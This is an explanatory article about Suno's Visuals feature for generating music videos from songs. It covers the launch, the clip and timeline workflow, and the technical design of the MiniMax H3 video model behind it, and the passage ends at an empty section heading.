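# Suno Visuals, a tool that makes AI music videos from songs

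## Suno and the launch of Visuals

Visuals generates short videos and still images to go with songs. Suno, an American company best known for software that turns a line of text into a song, released it on 17 November 2026. The user picks a song from their Suno library, describes a scene or supplies a picture, and receives a clip of up to 15 seconds. If a character sings, its mouth moves with the words. Users can extend the clip, edit it with more text, and join several clips into a full music video.

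### Songs from text

Four former colleagues from the financial technology company Kensho founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. One of them, Mikey Shulman, is its chief executive. According to Tianshi (2026), in *Suno*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, the founders first planned to build software for searching and analysing music libraries, but dropped that plan in favour of an after-hours experiment in generating music. Suno released its song generator as a bot on the chat service Discord in mid-2023 and as a web app in December 2023. Phone apps followed, and Suno dates the Android version to December 2024.

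Suno makes songs with a generative model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large number of examples and uses them to produce new material of the same kind. The user gives the model a prompt, which is text, with any images or sound, that describes what to make. A prompt can be very short, such as "Create a rap song about walking my dog", an example on Suno's App Store page. From a request like that, the model produces the words, melody, voice and instruments.

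In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Shulman described the raw material as a bare sound wave, measured 48,000 times a second, with no musical rules such as the twelve notes of the Western scale built in. At that rate, a three-minute song comes to more than eight million numbers. Generative models commonly handle this much data by dividing it into tokens, small units that the model processes one by one or in batches. A token is a word or part of a word in text, but it can represent a fraction of a second in sound, or a small patch of the picture over a few frames in video. More tokens require more computing, and a few seconds of video can take a great many, which partly explains why Suno generated songs for years before it offered videos of any length.

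By the autumn of 2026, Suno users could do more than generate songs from written descriptions. The company's feature history, Suno's *What's New*, lists tools for rewriting the lyrics of one section, cropping a song, splitting it into separate vocal and instrumental tracks, remaking it in another style and combining two songs into one. Users could upload a hummed tune or a voice memo as a starting point, or record their own voice once and use it for the vocals on later songs. Subscribers to Premier, the more expensive of Suno's two paid plans at the time, also had Studio, a browser-based workstation for arranging and mixing a song track by track.

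Suno's newest song models date from September 2026. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) presents three: v6, the flagship; v6-wild, a less predictable version for experiments; and v6-mini, a faster version. V6-mini is open to everybody, while the other two are for paying subscribers. All three generate up to eight minutes of music at a time, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*, and they accept corrections in plain language, such as asking for a gospel choir to sing the chorus. Suno developed them with several music companies, including Warner Music Group, and is retiring its older models.

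More than 100 million people have used Suno by the company's own count, and more than 2 million pay for it, Axios reported in *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* when v6 was released. The first figure includes everyone who has ever tried the service, so the number of subscribers is a better measure of steady demand. Axios also put Suno's annual recurring revenue, the income that current subscriptions would bring in over a full year, at more than $300 million as of February 2026. That is about $12.50 a month per subscriber. Pro costs $10 a month and Premier costs $30, so most subscribers are probably on Pro.

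Investors have valued Suno on its growth. According to Tianshi's profile of the company, it was valued at $500 million in May 2024, $2.45 billion in November 2025 and $5.4 billion in June 2026, when it raised $400 million. Users were generating 7 million songs a day as of December 2025, according to the same profile. Casual users are the largest group of customers, ahead of professional musicians and of podcasters and video makers who need music for their work. This matters for a video tool because most casual users have no camera crew or film-editing experience.

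### Pictures and video on Suno before Visuals

gen-ai.news' *Suno's new Visuals feature pairs AI-generated music with AI-generated video* (2026), a summary of a report in the technology publication The Decoder, describes Suno's output before November 2026 as audio only. This is a mistake. Suno had been adding pictures to its songs for about two years, and some of those pictures already moved.

An early Suno feature called Scenes made soundtracks from photos or videos. It was at first available only on iPhones in the United States. Suno later let users replace a song's still cover with a looping video of up to 10 seconds, but they had to supply the video themselves.

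Hooks, a TikTok-like feature for short music videos, followed on 22 September 2025. Users chose a song, added their own video and published the result for others to watch, comment on and remix. Suno could add the lyrics as captions. Making a Hook used no credits, the prepaid units that users spend to generate songs. Suno's *Introducing Hooks!* (2025) states that the company did not generate the video, so the feature did not help users who had a song but no footage.

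Animated cover art came closer to what Visuals does. Jack Righteous' *Suno Animated Cover Art*, a guide for users, describes three ways to make an animated cover: Suno could animate an existing cover, generate a short looping video from a text description, or generate a still image from text and then animate it. A later update, released between Suno's v5.5 song model in March 2026 and v6 in September, let people rework a cover with text prompts and get the result as an image or a video.

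Suno was already generating video before it launched Visuals. But all three methods in Jack Righteous' guide start from a picture or text and don't use the song. A cover might drift or shimmer while the track played, but nothing made it change at the chorus. The main differences in Visuals are that it uses the song as part of the input, makes longer clips and provides a way to join them.

### The announcement of 17 November

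Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, announced Visuals on the company's blog. He had joined Suno in November 2024. *Introducing Visuals* (Brody, 2026) describes the launch as the company's second step beyond music. The first was Speech, released in beta on 1 October 2026, which generates spoken text and background music together, such as a bedtime story over soft piano or a pep talk over stadium drums. Brody calls the wider field "creative entertainment", meaning that people without training make things largely for pleasure. It includes poems, meditations and now videos.

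Visuals makes ordinary video clips, lyric videos in which the words of the song move on screen with the beat, and still images that can serve as album covers. Users can start from a photograph or other image of their own, or from a set of original characters that Suno supplies.

Brody claims that the clips follow the song's structure, respond to its lyrics, and lip sync, meaning that characters' mouth movements match the words being sung. Lip sync is the easiest claim to judge, because viewers quickly notice when mouth and voice don't match. The post illustrates the claims with 13 sample clips, including *Astronaut*, *Chrome Diva* and *Crochet*. Suno selected them, so they show what the tool can do when it works well but are weak evidence of how the average attempt turns out. In *Suno Visuals de muziekgenerator maakt nu ook videoclips* (2026), Hans, who writes for the Dutch music site Digimuziek,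 called the demonstration results astonishing but left open whether users would get similar results at home.

Video prompts also need a different vocabulary. A song prompt names a genre, a mood or a singer, while a video prompt may have to specify the light, lens, weather and camera movement, which few people who make songs for fun have had to think about. Suno's *Visuals Inspiration Guide* is meant to help with this. It sorts short clips into groups such as animation, colour, composition and camera moves, and gives a line of text to copy into a prompt for each clip. The looks include a theatre of wire marionettes and a miniature village of card houses and cotton snow.

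### Why now

Brody writes that video had always been the logical next step, but until recently it was so slow and expensive to generate that only large companies could afford it. A new generation of models has changed this.

The post gives no figures for speed or cost, before or after, and does not name the models. Hans reported that Suno's FAQ does name a model, H3 Move, which is a version of the H3 video model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Some of the first coverage missed this, including the gen-ai.news summary of The Decoder's report, which said Suno had disclosed nothing about the model. In China, 东方财富网's *AI音乐巨头Suno进军视频生成赛道 底层能力来自中国模型* (2026), published the day after the launch, mentioned the technology's Chinese origin in its headline.

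MiniMax describes H3 as an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it produces. When a developer publishes them, other companies can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, subject to the developer's licence. This allows a music company to offer video without training a large video model from scratch, which is slow and costly. The developer may still keep the training data private or charge for some uses.

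The dates support Brody's explanation, since MiniMax released H3 in the summer of 2026 and Suno had a product built on it by mid-November. But the explanation is a little too neat, because Suno could already give ordinary users some generated video, in the form of animated covers, before H3 existed. Those were short loops with no singing to match. The new models seem to have lowered the cost of a particular kind of video, one long enough to hold a sung line and matched closely enough to the sound to be worth watching with it. Videos still cost extra, as users buy Visuals credits separately from song credits.

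### Web, iOS and Android

Reports differ on where people could first use Visuals. Brody wrote in a post that the tool launched the same day on the web, iOS and Android. Two days later, Hans wrote that it worked only on the web and that, according to Suno, the apps would follow within a few weeks.

The announcement is the better authority because it comes from the company that released the product and gives the exact day. TecStudio's *Suno cria vídeos de até 15 segundos para acompanhar músicas* (2026), a Brazilian report from 18 November, also lists all three platforms, but it may be repeating Suno. gen-ai.news' *Suno now lets you make AI videos for your AI music* (2026) is more useful. It summarises a report in The Verge and describes where the controls are. On both desktop and mobile, Visuals has its own tab inside Create, the part of Suno where people make songs. On the web, users can also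 open it from the three-dot menu beside any song in their library. This difference between the phone app and the website suggests that someone had looked at both, or at least had instructions for both.

Hans does not say where Suno promised that the apps would come later. An older help page may still have been online, or the app updates may have been rolling out gradually and not yet reached the Netherlands. Either would explain why the two accounts differ, but both are guesses. The evidence so far suggests that Visuals was available on the web, iOS and Android from 17 November 2026, with slightly more ways to reach it on the website.

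## Making a clip and joining clips into a full video

To make a full music video in Visuals, the user generates clips from the song, then arranges them on a timeline. Brody covers this in a few sentences, and Hans covers it in more detail. 东方财富网 describes the tutorial video that Suno published with the tool.

### From a song to a clip

The user drags a song from their library into the Visuals tab, or finds the song first and chooses "Create Visual". This may not have worked on phones at launch. 东方财富网 and Hans both wrote that the mobile version would follow within weeks, which makes Brody's account of a same-day release on all three platforms less certain.

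A clip can last up to 15 seconds, the same limit as H3's, so it covers only a small part of most songs. Neither Brody nor Hans explains how the user selects that part. The choice matters most when a character sings, because the character will start mid-line if the selected part does.

Next, the user chooses one of Suno's characters or uploads their own image as the starting point for the picture. To upload an image, they must confirm that they have the rights to it, and Suno's filters must accept it. Users can probably also start from text alone. H3 can make video from just a prompt, and Brody says Suno added the characters because a blank canvas is the hardest part of any creative tool, which suggests that users can still start with a blank one.

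The text prompt then describes what should happen and how it should look. Suno's *Visuals Inspiration Guide* illustrates the range of options in eleven groups. One group, "Time and cuts", covers how long each moment lasts and what follows it. Some entries show the same footage in several styles, which makes it easier to see what changing the style does. Users can copy a single line or open the full prompt for a sample clip in Visuals and work from that.

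The model may not follow every instruction in a long prompt. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) compared H3 with Seedance 2.5, a rival model from ByteDance, using the same script. It called for a 15-second single take in a natural history museum at midnight, in which a fox runs into the hall, meets a Tyrannosaurus skeleton that is coming to life and touches it with its nose. The camera had to swoop down, follow the fox from a low angle and whip round. H3's video looked cinematic and kept the museum consistent, but left out most of the shot instructions. Seedance carried out the camera moves but muddled the space. Suno has since adapted H3 for music videos, so H3 Move may follow instructions better or worse. Still, a user who wants a particular camera move would do well to ask for little else.

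Users can also choose the clip's length and quality. Hans mentions two quality levels, Standard and Fast. Fast uses fewer Visual credits, so it makes sense to try out an idea in Fast first, although a Standard clip from the same prompt may look different.

Suno then returns two versions of the clip. Video models generally start each attempt from fresh random noise, so the same prompt can produce a different face, gesture or camera path. For a single clip, the user can keep whichever version they prefer, but in a longer video the less attractive version may fit better with the clips before and after it.

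### Editing on the timeline

The second stage takes place in the Visuals Editor, where clips sit on a timeline in the order they will play. Users can extend, cut or move a clip, or change it with a new text prompt. Suno calls the resulting longer video a Sequence.

Extending a clip requires the model to generate more video, while cutting and moving only rearrange existing footage. Cutting can therefore save a clip that goes wrong near the end. If a hand deforms in the last three seconds of a 15-second clip, the user can keep the first 12 seconds and fill the gap with something else.

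Moving a clip is harder than in a silent film, because Visuals makes each clip for a particular passage of the song. A clip of someone singing the first verse will look wrong over the second because the words are different. A clip of the chorus might work over a later chorus if the singer's timing is nearly the same. Footage with no visible singer, such as an empty street or a crowd seen from behind, can go almost anywhere, though its movements may no longer match the beat. Cutting two seconds from one clip could also make every later clip play two seconds before its words, unless the editor keeps each clip at its original point in the song. It isn't clear from Hans's description which happens.

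Re-prompting lets the user ask for a change to an existing clip, such as rain instead of sunshine. It is unclear from Brody's and Hans's descriptions whether this changes only the requested part or regenerates the whole clip. If it regenerates the whole clip, the singer may also change slightly.

### A three-minute song

A three-minute song needs at least twelve 15-second clips with eleven joins between them, or eighteen 10-second clips with seventeen joins. If Suno returns two versions each time, making the twelve-clip video means watching at least 24 versions, and more if any first attempt produces nothing usable.

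Twelve is also a low estimate because songs rarely divide into 15-second parts. In a song at 120 beats a minute with four beats to the bar, each bar lasts two seconds. An eight-bar phrase, a very common length in pop music, therefore lasts 16 seconds, which is one second too long for a single clip. At 128 beats a minute, the same phrase would fit exactly.

The table shows an invented three-minute song at 120 beats per minute. The user wants a new clip at the start of every section.

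| Section | Bars | Seconds | Clips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intro | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Verse 1 | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| Chorus 1 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Verse 2 | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| Chorus 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Bridge | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Final chorus | 16 | 32 | 3 |
| Outro | 14 | 28 | 2 |
| **Total** | **90** | **180** | **18** |

The user could get closer to twelve by letting some clips span two sections. Brody says clips follow the song's structure, so a clip that starts in the last bars of a verse might change by itself when the chorus arrives. But the user would then depend on the model to time the change correctly, while joining two clips on the timeline lets them place it exactly.

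At each of the seventeen joins in the table, the user decides whether to continue the shot or start a new one. They might extend the shot across the three clips of the first verse, so that the singer keeps walking down the same street, and start a new clip at the chorus, with the singer on a rooftop or no singer at all. They also choose where in the music each join falls. A cut on the first beat of a bar usually feels deliberate, while a cut in the middle of a sung word draws attention to any difference in the singer's mouth between the two clips.

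### Keeping a character the same

The model makes each clip from that clip's own input, so a new clip may not match the last one. A phrase like "a woman in a red coat" fits many faces and coats. In the second clip, her coat may be longer, her chin may be narrower, or the street may have different shop fronts. The lighting may also change from noon to dusk if the prompt does not mention the time of day.

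Some of these changes do little harm, since music videos often jump between places and outfits. A change of face is more serious because viewers may think they are seeing a second singer.

The most obvious way to keep clips consistent is to start each one from the same Suno character or uploaded picture, because an image specifies far more than a description does. But a portrait from the front doesn't show the back of a jacket or the singer's shoes, so the model has to make those up each time. Users can also repeat the same wording for clothes, place and light in every prompt. A strong overall style may help too. For example, a coat can't change from red to orange in a black-and-white video.

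Brody presents the characters as a way to get started and doesn't promise that they will look identical from clip to clip. Neither he nor Hans mentions a control for keeping a character the same across a Sequence, though Suno could build one using functions H3 has. In ComfyUI, a program for running generative models, H3 users can supply reference images or video to keep the same subject throughout a clip, and they can set the clip's first frame, last frame or both (Rob and Rolland, 2026, *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI*).

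These functions also suggest how extending a clip might work. If Suno uses the last frame of the old clip as the first frame of the new one, the singer's clothes, position and light will match at the join. But anything outside that frame is lost. If the singer has just turned away, the model has no face to copy and may give her a different one when she turns back. A single frame also doesn't show how fast she was moving. Giving the model the last few seconds of video instead could preserve more of this information. Brody doesn't say which method Visuals uses, but either would preserve more than generating a new clip from text alone.

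Small errors can build up when a clip is extended, because each extension is based on footage the model has already generated. A face that changes slightly at every join may look quite different after ten joins. Making each new clip from the original portrait avoids this, but the singer's pose and surroundings will probably change abruptly between clips.

For the song in the table, a sensible compromise would be to extend the shot within each section and return to the portrait at the start of each new one. The shot would then continue across ten joins and change at the other seven, where listeners already expect something new. No shot would need more than two extensions.

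虎嗅网's test offers limited support for this plan. H3 tended to keep people, setting and light consistent within a clip, even when that meant ignoring instructions. But both H3 and Seedance failed at a harder task, generating robot training data from several camera positions. The views in such data have to match, as the shots in a music video do, but far more precisely.

### Lyric videos and still images

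Users can set the font and colour of the words in lyric videos, according to *中国模型进入美国AI音乐平台，MiniMax H3支撑Suno视频新功能* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site ifanr. 东方财富网 reports that these settings are on the timeline, which users edit after the model has generated the clip. This suggests that the editor lays the words over the picture as a separate layer. If so, users can change the lettering without regenerating the video, and the words stay correctly spelled even when the picture has errors.

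A lyric video is also easier to keep consistent. It doesn't need a singer, so there may be no face to match or mouth to synchronise, and the words give viewers something to follow across the joins. The background could be a slow view of the sea or abstract shapes. Brody and Hans give no maximum length for lyric videos, so it's unclear whether a user can make one for a whole song in one go or has to join clips to make the background.

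Still images are simpler to make than clips because the user doesn't have to choose a passage or join anything. According to gen-ai.news, the user types a prompt and gets a picture for an album cover or a thumbnail, the small preview image for a video on a website. A still image can also be useful for making a video. For example, the user could make a portrait of an invented singer, correct it until the face and clothes are right, and then start each clip from it. A picture made in Visuals would presumably count as the user's own image.

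### Export

Hans lists three formats for the finished video, given as ratios of width to height: upright (9:16), square (1:1) and wide (16:9). Upright video fills a phone screen and suits TikTok, while wide video suits YouTube on a computer or television. Suno embeds a watermark in the video before it leaves the platform.

It is better to choose the format before making the first clip, though users can apparently set it later. 东方财富网 mentions the choice of ratio among the last steps, but neither it nor Hans explains how Visuals converts a video from one shape to another. If it crops the picture, a wide video made upright at full height keeps less than a third of the image, and a singer standing at the side could disappear. A square crop keeps about 56 per cent. Someone who wants the same video on both TikTok and YouTube would be safer keeping the singer near the middle of every shot.

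## The video model behind Visuals

Suno has disclosed little about H3 Move beyond its name and the fact that it is based on MiniMax's H3. Both details appear on Suno's product page, according to 东方财富网. Brody writes only that Suno optimized the model to complement users' music and added safeguards against misuse. According to ifanr, he also said Suno used its own data for the optimization.

Suno has not disclosed what that data was, how much there was or which parts of H3 it changed. It also hasn't disclosed who runs the model. If another company's servers make the videos, a personal photograph used to start a clip would leave Suno.

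H3 itself is much better documented. MiniMax published its weights in August 2026, and within 100 days other developers had built more than 1,400 models on it, by ifanr's count. Companies have made several versions, including H3 Move, Pika's H3 Flex, and fal's H3 Max, which is meant for real-time video.

MiniMax promised a full technical report when it launched H3. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026), published in October, cites such a report but doesn't link to it. Most of the public detail about H3 comes from MiniMax's shorter documents and from engineers who have taken the model apart to make it faster. H3 Move presumably has the same basic design, since changing it would have required Suno to retrain most of the model. Suno could more easily have replaced the software around the model.

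### From prompt to description

A request to H3 first goes through a preprocessing system, H3-Context-IR. According to MiniMax's model card, the document that accompanies the weights, a chain of models works out how the user's text, pictures and recordings relate to each other, fills in missing details and writes a structured description for the video model.

One of the card's examples, for a 10-second scene on a starship, reads like a shooting script and has more detail than most people would write in a prompt. The description gives the captain's age, hair and uniform, and puts a cut to her face at 4.5 seconds. Separate fields describe the sounds of the ship and the orchestral music.

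H3 needs this much detail because of how MiniMax trained it. According to MiniMax's launch post, the company built a system to describe its training material, typically condensing about 100,000 tokens of analysis to about 4,000. A one-line prompt is therefore very different from the descriptions in H3's training data. MiniMax calls the preprocessing critical to the quality of the result.

The published weights don't include this preprocessing system because it depends on models that MiniMax hosts. Developers can send their requests to MiniMax for preprocessing or build their own system. Suno must have done one of these or gone without. Building its own would make sense, because Suno already has the lyrics of the songs it generates and could write the start of a chorus into the description as a cue. That could make clips follow a song more closely without changing the video model.

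### Compressing picture and sound

A 15-second clip at 1344 by 768 pixels has about 360 frames, which takes more than a billion numbers to store at three colour values per pixel. H3 does its main work on a latent, a much smaller set of numbers that represents the clip.

An autoencoder produces the latent. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses the video and a decoder that rebuilds it. Developers train them together, adjusting both to reduce the difference between the original video and the rebuilt one. The encoder learns to keep details the decoder couldn't otherwise reconstruct, such as the position of an arm, and to use few numbers for parts the decoder can easily fill in, such as a plain wall.

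H3's video autoencoder reduces width and height by a factor of 16 and time by a factor of four. It stores 24 numbers for each remaining position. A block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames has 3,072 colour values, so storing 24 numbers is a 128-fold reduction. H3 then combines each square of four neighbouring positions into one token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels and holds 96 numbers. If a singer's whole body is in the shot, the mouth may be smaller than a single token.

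Sound has its own autoencoder, which handles the left and right channels separately. It turns each second of a channel from 32,000 measurements into 40 latent tokens, so 15 seconds of stereo takes 1,200 tokens, about one per cent of the number used for the picture.

H3 processes text with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight language model that can also process images. H3 uses the numbers from the model's 50th layer, which represent the meaning of the prompt, rather than the words the model would write in reply. Pictures the user supplies go through both Qwen and the video autoencoder. Roughly speaking, Qwen captures what a picture shows, and the autoencoder captures what it looks like. Sound goes only through the audio autoencoder.

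### One transformer for picture and sound

H3 puts all these tokens into one long sequence. *Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA on making the model faster, gives the order as text, then any reference pictures or video, then sound, then the new video. A transformer with 33 billion parameters, or weights, then processes the sequence in 50 successive blocks. *MiniMax H3*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running AI models, gives 52 blocks, which may include two small ones that prepare the text.

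The central operation in each block is attention, which lets every token draw on information from the others. The model calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token in the sequence. The better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the result. For token i, with query q, keys k and values v:

output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

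Here d is the length of a query, and the division makes the weights w add up to one. A token for a singer's lips might give large weights to the sound at that moment, the word in the description and the face in a reference picture. Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the tokens, so H3 also encodes each token's position in time, height and width.

MiniMax's H3 uses the same attention layers for text, picture and sound, so information can flow between sound and picture in every block. Some other systems make a silent video first and add sound afterwards. *Soundwich* (2026), a paper on controlling the sounds in generated video, shows one use of H3's design. Its method moved a cat's cry to a different time in a scene and replaced a line spoken by a detective, then had H3 refine the video to match the edited sound.

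### From noise to picture

H3 is a diffusion model, which means that it starts with random noise and removes it gradually. To train such a model, developers add noise to the latents of real videos and have the model predict how to undo the damage. Li and colleagues mention that H3 predicts "velocities", and vLLM's settings for the model include a "flow shift". Both terms belong to a common type of diffusion called flow matching. It mixes a real latent x with random noise ε in varying proportions:

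z = (1 − σ)x + σε

When σ is 1, z is pure noise, and when σ is 0, it is the clean latent. The velocity is ε − x, the direction in which z moves as the noise increases. To make a new clip, the model starts at σ = 1, predicts the velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this until σ reaches 0. The original H3 takes 49 steps, and the transformer processes the whole sequence at each one.

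The early steps determine the scene's layout and movement, and the later ones add fine detail. Li and colleagues used this to reduce computation by taking four steps at half the width and height, enlarging the result, and taking three more at full size with a different model, LTX-2.5. This division between early and late steps also helps explain why the two versions Suno returns for a prompt, which probably start from different noise, can differ in composition as well as in small details.

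The steps are not evenly spaced. According to vLLM, σ stays above 0.97 for the first 14 of the 49, so H3 spends more than a quarter of its steps on a picture that is still almost entirely noise. The guide uses a different setting for sound. The standard formula for these schedules gives the same 14 steps. It also implies that the picture is half noise after about 45 steps and the sound after about 37. So when H3 makes both, the sound takes shape first and the picture can be fitted to it. Visuals starts with a finished song, so it has to supply the sound another way, probably as reference audio.

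Many diffusion models run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two outputs to follow the prompt more closely. H3 needs only one run per step because, according to *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), its weights already include the effect of this technique.

After the last step, the decoders turn the latents back into frames and stereo sound. The picture decoder decodes tiles separately and then blends them together. Li and colleagues counted 196 tiles for a five-second clip.

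### The second pass, to 2K

The open-weight part of H3 makes video whose shorter side is 768 pixels, a little sharper than 720p high definition. MiniMax adds a second pass, H3-Regenerate-2K, to make 2K video, whose shorter side is 1440 pixels.

MiniMax increases a clip's resolution by giving the finished clip back to H3, along with the original description and reference pictures, and having H3 generate it again. If a shop sign is illegible in the first version, H3 can still get its wording from the description, whereas conventional upscaling software has to guess the missing detail from the video alone.

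A 2K frame of 2560 by 1440 pixels needs 3,600 tokens, about 3.6 times as many as a 1344 by 768 frame. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, to nearly 13 times as much.

MiniMax did not include the 2K module in its first release. ifanr reports that NVIDIA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since published weights for their own module, Open-H3-Regenerate-2K. Suno could use that module, pay MiniMax for the original or leave clips at 768 pixels. Brody's announcement gives no resolution. The difference between 768 pixels and 2K would be easy to miss on a phone but could show on a television, especially in distant faces.

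### Why a clip ends at 15 seconds

H3 makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds, and Visuals has the same upper limit. Neither company explains the limit, but the number of tokens may be the reason.

At 1344 by 768 pixels, each latent frame is 42 tokens wide and 24 high, or 1,008 tokens in total. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, which fourfold compression in time reduces to 90 latent frames. The whole clip is therefore 90,720 tokens.

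The real number is probably closer to 108,000. According to Li and colleagues, H3 compresses video in separate chunks of 17 frames. Autoencoders of this kind usually store the first frame of a chunk by itself and the rest in groups of four, so 17 frames become five latent frames. According to MiniMax's guide to running H3 (2026), the number of frames must be five more than a multiple of 17. The closest fit to 15 seconds is 362 frames, which become 107 latent frames.

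A measurement by Li and colleagues supports the higher figure. They split a typical sequence across four processors with 9,562 tokens on each, or 38,248 in total. They don't give the clip's length, but most of their tests use five seconds. A five-second clip has 37,296 picture tokens by the higher count, which leaves about 950 for text and sound. It has only about 31,000 by the simpler count, which leaves about 7,000 that would be hard to account for.

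The 17-frame rule also limits where a clip can end, because the permitted lengths are about 0.7 seconds apart. In a song at 120 beats a minute, four bars last eight seconds, or 192 frames, which is a permitted length. Seven bars last 336 frames, but the nearest permitted lengths are 328 and 345, so Visuals or the user would have to trim a longer clip to end it on the beat.

With 108,000 tokens, one attention layer makes nearly 12 billion comparisons. To make a single clip, H3 repeats this in each of its 50 blocks at each of 49 steps. If the clip were twice as long, each layer would make four times as many comparisons. The table shows the work needed for a three-minute video, where 1 is the work for one 15-second clip.

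| Method | Tokens processed together | Attention work | Other work in the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 15-second clip | 108,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve separate clips | 108,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Three minutes in one run | 1.3 million | 144 | 12 |

A single run would therefore need 12 times as much attention work as twelve separate clips. Total time would differ by less, because only attention grows with the square of the length. Li and colleagues timed the original H3 on one processor at 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and the longest clip took 5.7 times as long as the shortest. A formula with one part proportional to length and another proportional to its square fits all three timings to within one per cent. In that formula, the squared part accounts for 46 per cent of the time for a five-second clip and 72 per cent for a 15-second one. If the pattern continued, three minutes in one run would take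 about nine times as long as twelve clips, assuming the processor had enough memory.

Splitting the video into clips saves this work but makes the video less consistent. In a single run, a token in the last chorus could use information directly from the tokens that show the singer's face in the first verse. Tokens in separate clips have no such connection, so characters can change from clip to clip.

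Sparse attention reduces the computation by skipping most of the comparisons. Tokens in a shot of a dark street may depend on information from the same street a second earlier, but very little on a patch of sky ten seconds away. The software first roughly compares blocks of tokens, then does the full calculation only for the blocks that seem to matter.

How much this helps with long videos depends on the rule for choosing blocks. If each block draws on a fixed number of others, the main work grows in proportion to the video's length, and three minutes would need about 12 times the attention work of one clip instead of 144. If each block draws on a fixed share of the others, the work still grows with the square of the length, but there is less of it at any given length. Li and colleagues keep the blocks whose scores are well above average. If the scores followed a bell curve, their settings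 would keep about 16 per cent of blocks in the first step and 7 per cent in the last.

At 15 seconds, sparse attention saves a moderate amount of time. It cut the total by about a quarter in vLLM's figures for FastH3, a faster version of the model. It also carries a risk for music videos. Li and colleagues found that speech could get much worse even when the picture scored well, so they kept full attention for the text and sound tokens.

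MiniMax trained H3 to work with sparse attention but left the code for it out of the first release. Even with that code, a three-minute run would have to hold 1.3 million tokens in memory, and MiniMax's documents contain no evidence that H3 has learned to sustain a scene for that long. Sparse attention could make longer clips practical to compute, but H3 would probably need more training to generate them well.

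### How H3 compares with a competing model

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a paper by another video model's developers, compares that model's Pro version with H3 at making video from text alone and from a picture. H3 did better on most criteria, including visual quality, realistic motion and following the prompt. Developers have little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead, so this is fairly strong evidence that H3 is a good general model.

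However, many of the comparisons of speech quality and of the match between sound and picture ended in ties. These criteria are the closest to lip sync, which Visuals depends on most. H3's general lead over Kandinsky therefore doesn't show that it is better at making a character sing. The test also covered H3 rather than H3 Move, and Suno's changes could have made the model better at animating singing and worse at something else.

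### What Suno may have changed

Optimizing a model can take a little work or a lot. A common method is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, known as a LoRA adapter. MiniMax's guide to running H3 describes a recipe for this from an outside project, tested with 254 short video clips on eight processors. Brody's description would fit work on that scale, but it would also fit retraining all 33 billion parameters on millions of clips.

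*Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* describes training H3 to work in four or eight steps using 100,000 text prompts, without real videos to imitate. Suno may use a version like this for Fast, the cheaper of the two quality levels that Hans mentions. If so, users might notice lower quality most when characters move or sing, since MiniMax warns that an eight-step adapter can make motion and sound worse.

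Brody's mention of Suno's own data suggests that the company did more than make H3 faster. Videos already matched to songs would be the most useful data for teaching a model how pictures go with music. Suno has some in Hooks, where users add their own footage to tracks, but it hasn't said whether it used them.

It is also unclear which version of H3 Suno started from, because MiniMax publishes two sets of weights that are not interchangeable. The first makes video from text and can take a picture as the first or last frame. The second accepts up to nine pictures, three videos and three audio recordings as references. Only the second accepts sound, so it is the more likely basis for clips that follow a song. But the first is the one used to extend a clip from its last frame. Visuals may switch between the two, or Suno may have trained one model to do both.

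Suno probably runs H3 Move itself or through a cloud provider. The published weights would allow this, provided Suno had the separate licence that MiniMax requires in the United States. MiniMax also sells access to H3 on its own servers, but a version trained on Suno's data would need a special arrangement. Prompts and pictures could still reach MiniMax if Suno uses MiniMax's preprocessing system.

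## How the picture is matched to the song

Brody says that clips follow a song's structure, use its lyrics and include lip syncing. A clip can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, a singer's mouth may match every word while the shot changes half a beat late, or a perfectly timed video may have nothing to do with the song's subject. Suno hasn't explained how Visuals does any of this or published test results. The best available evidence comes from Suno's other features, MiniMax's documents about H3 and research on similar systems.

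### What each task needs

For lip sync, the video model needs a recording of the voice, preferably without the instruments, because a drum hit can hide a consonant. It also helps to have the lyrics and the time each word is sung. Matching cuts and movement to the music requires the times of the beats, the first beat of each bar and the start of each section. Matching images to the lyrics requires the text, plus the time of each line if the images should appear as their lines are sung.

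Suno probably has much of this for songs made on its own service. It has the lyrics, because the user typed them or Suno's software wrote them. Suno's *How to Use*, a help page for the song editor, describes a timeline with named sections, the song's tempo and an icon for getting stems, which are separate tracks for the voice and instruments. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), a release note from October, says that Studio detects the first beat in newly created audio, and now does this better for material without a clear rhythm, such as unaccompanied singing.

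Suno has to detect the beats because its song model produces only audio, without a list of beat times. The written lyrics may not match the recording exactly, since a generated singer can skip or repeat a word. Word timings are the least certain part. Suno presumably has some, since it could already caption Hooks with lyrics and its lyric videos show words in time with the song. But captions that appear a line at a time need far less precise timing than lip-syncing does.

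| Task | Information needed | What Suno probably has |
|---|---|---|
| Lip sync | Voice without instruments, words, time of each word | Vocal track, lyrics, at least rough timings |
| Cuts and movement | Beats, first beat of each bar, section changes | Tempo, detected first beats, named sections |
| Images that fit the lyrics | Full lyrics, time of each line | Full lyrics, at least rough timings |

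The right-hand column is inferred from Suno's other tools, and Suno hasn't confirmed that Visuals uses any of this information. If a user uploaded their own recording, Suno might have to transcribe the words first.

### How a song can enter H3

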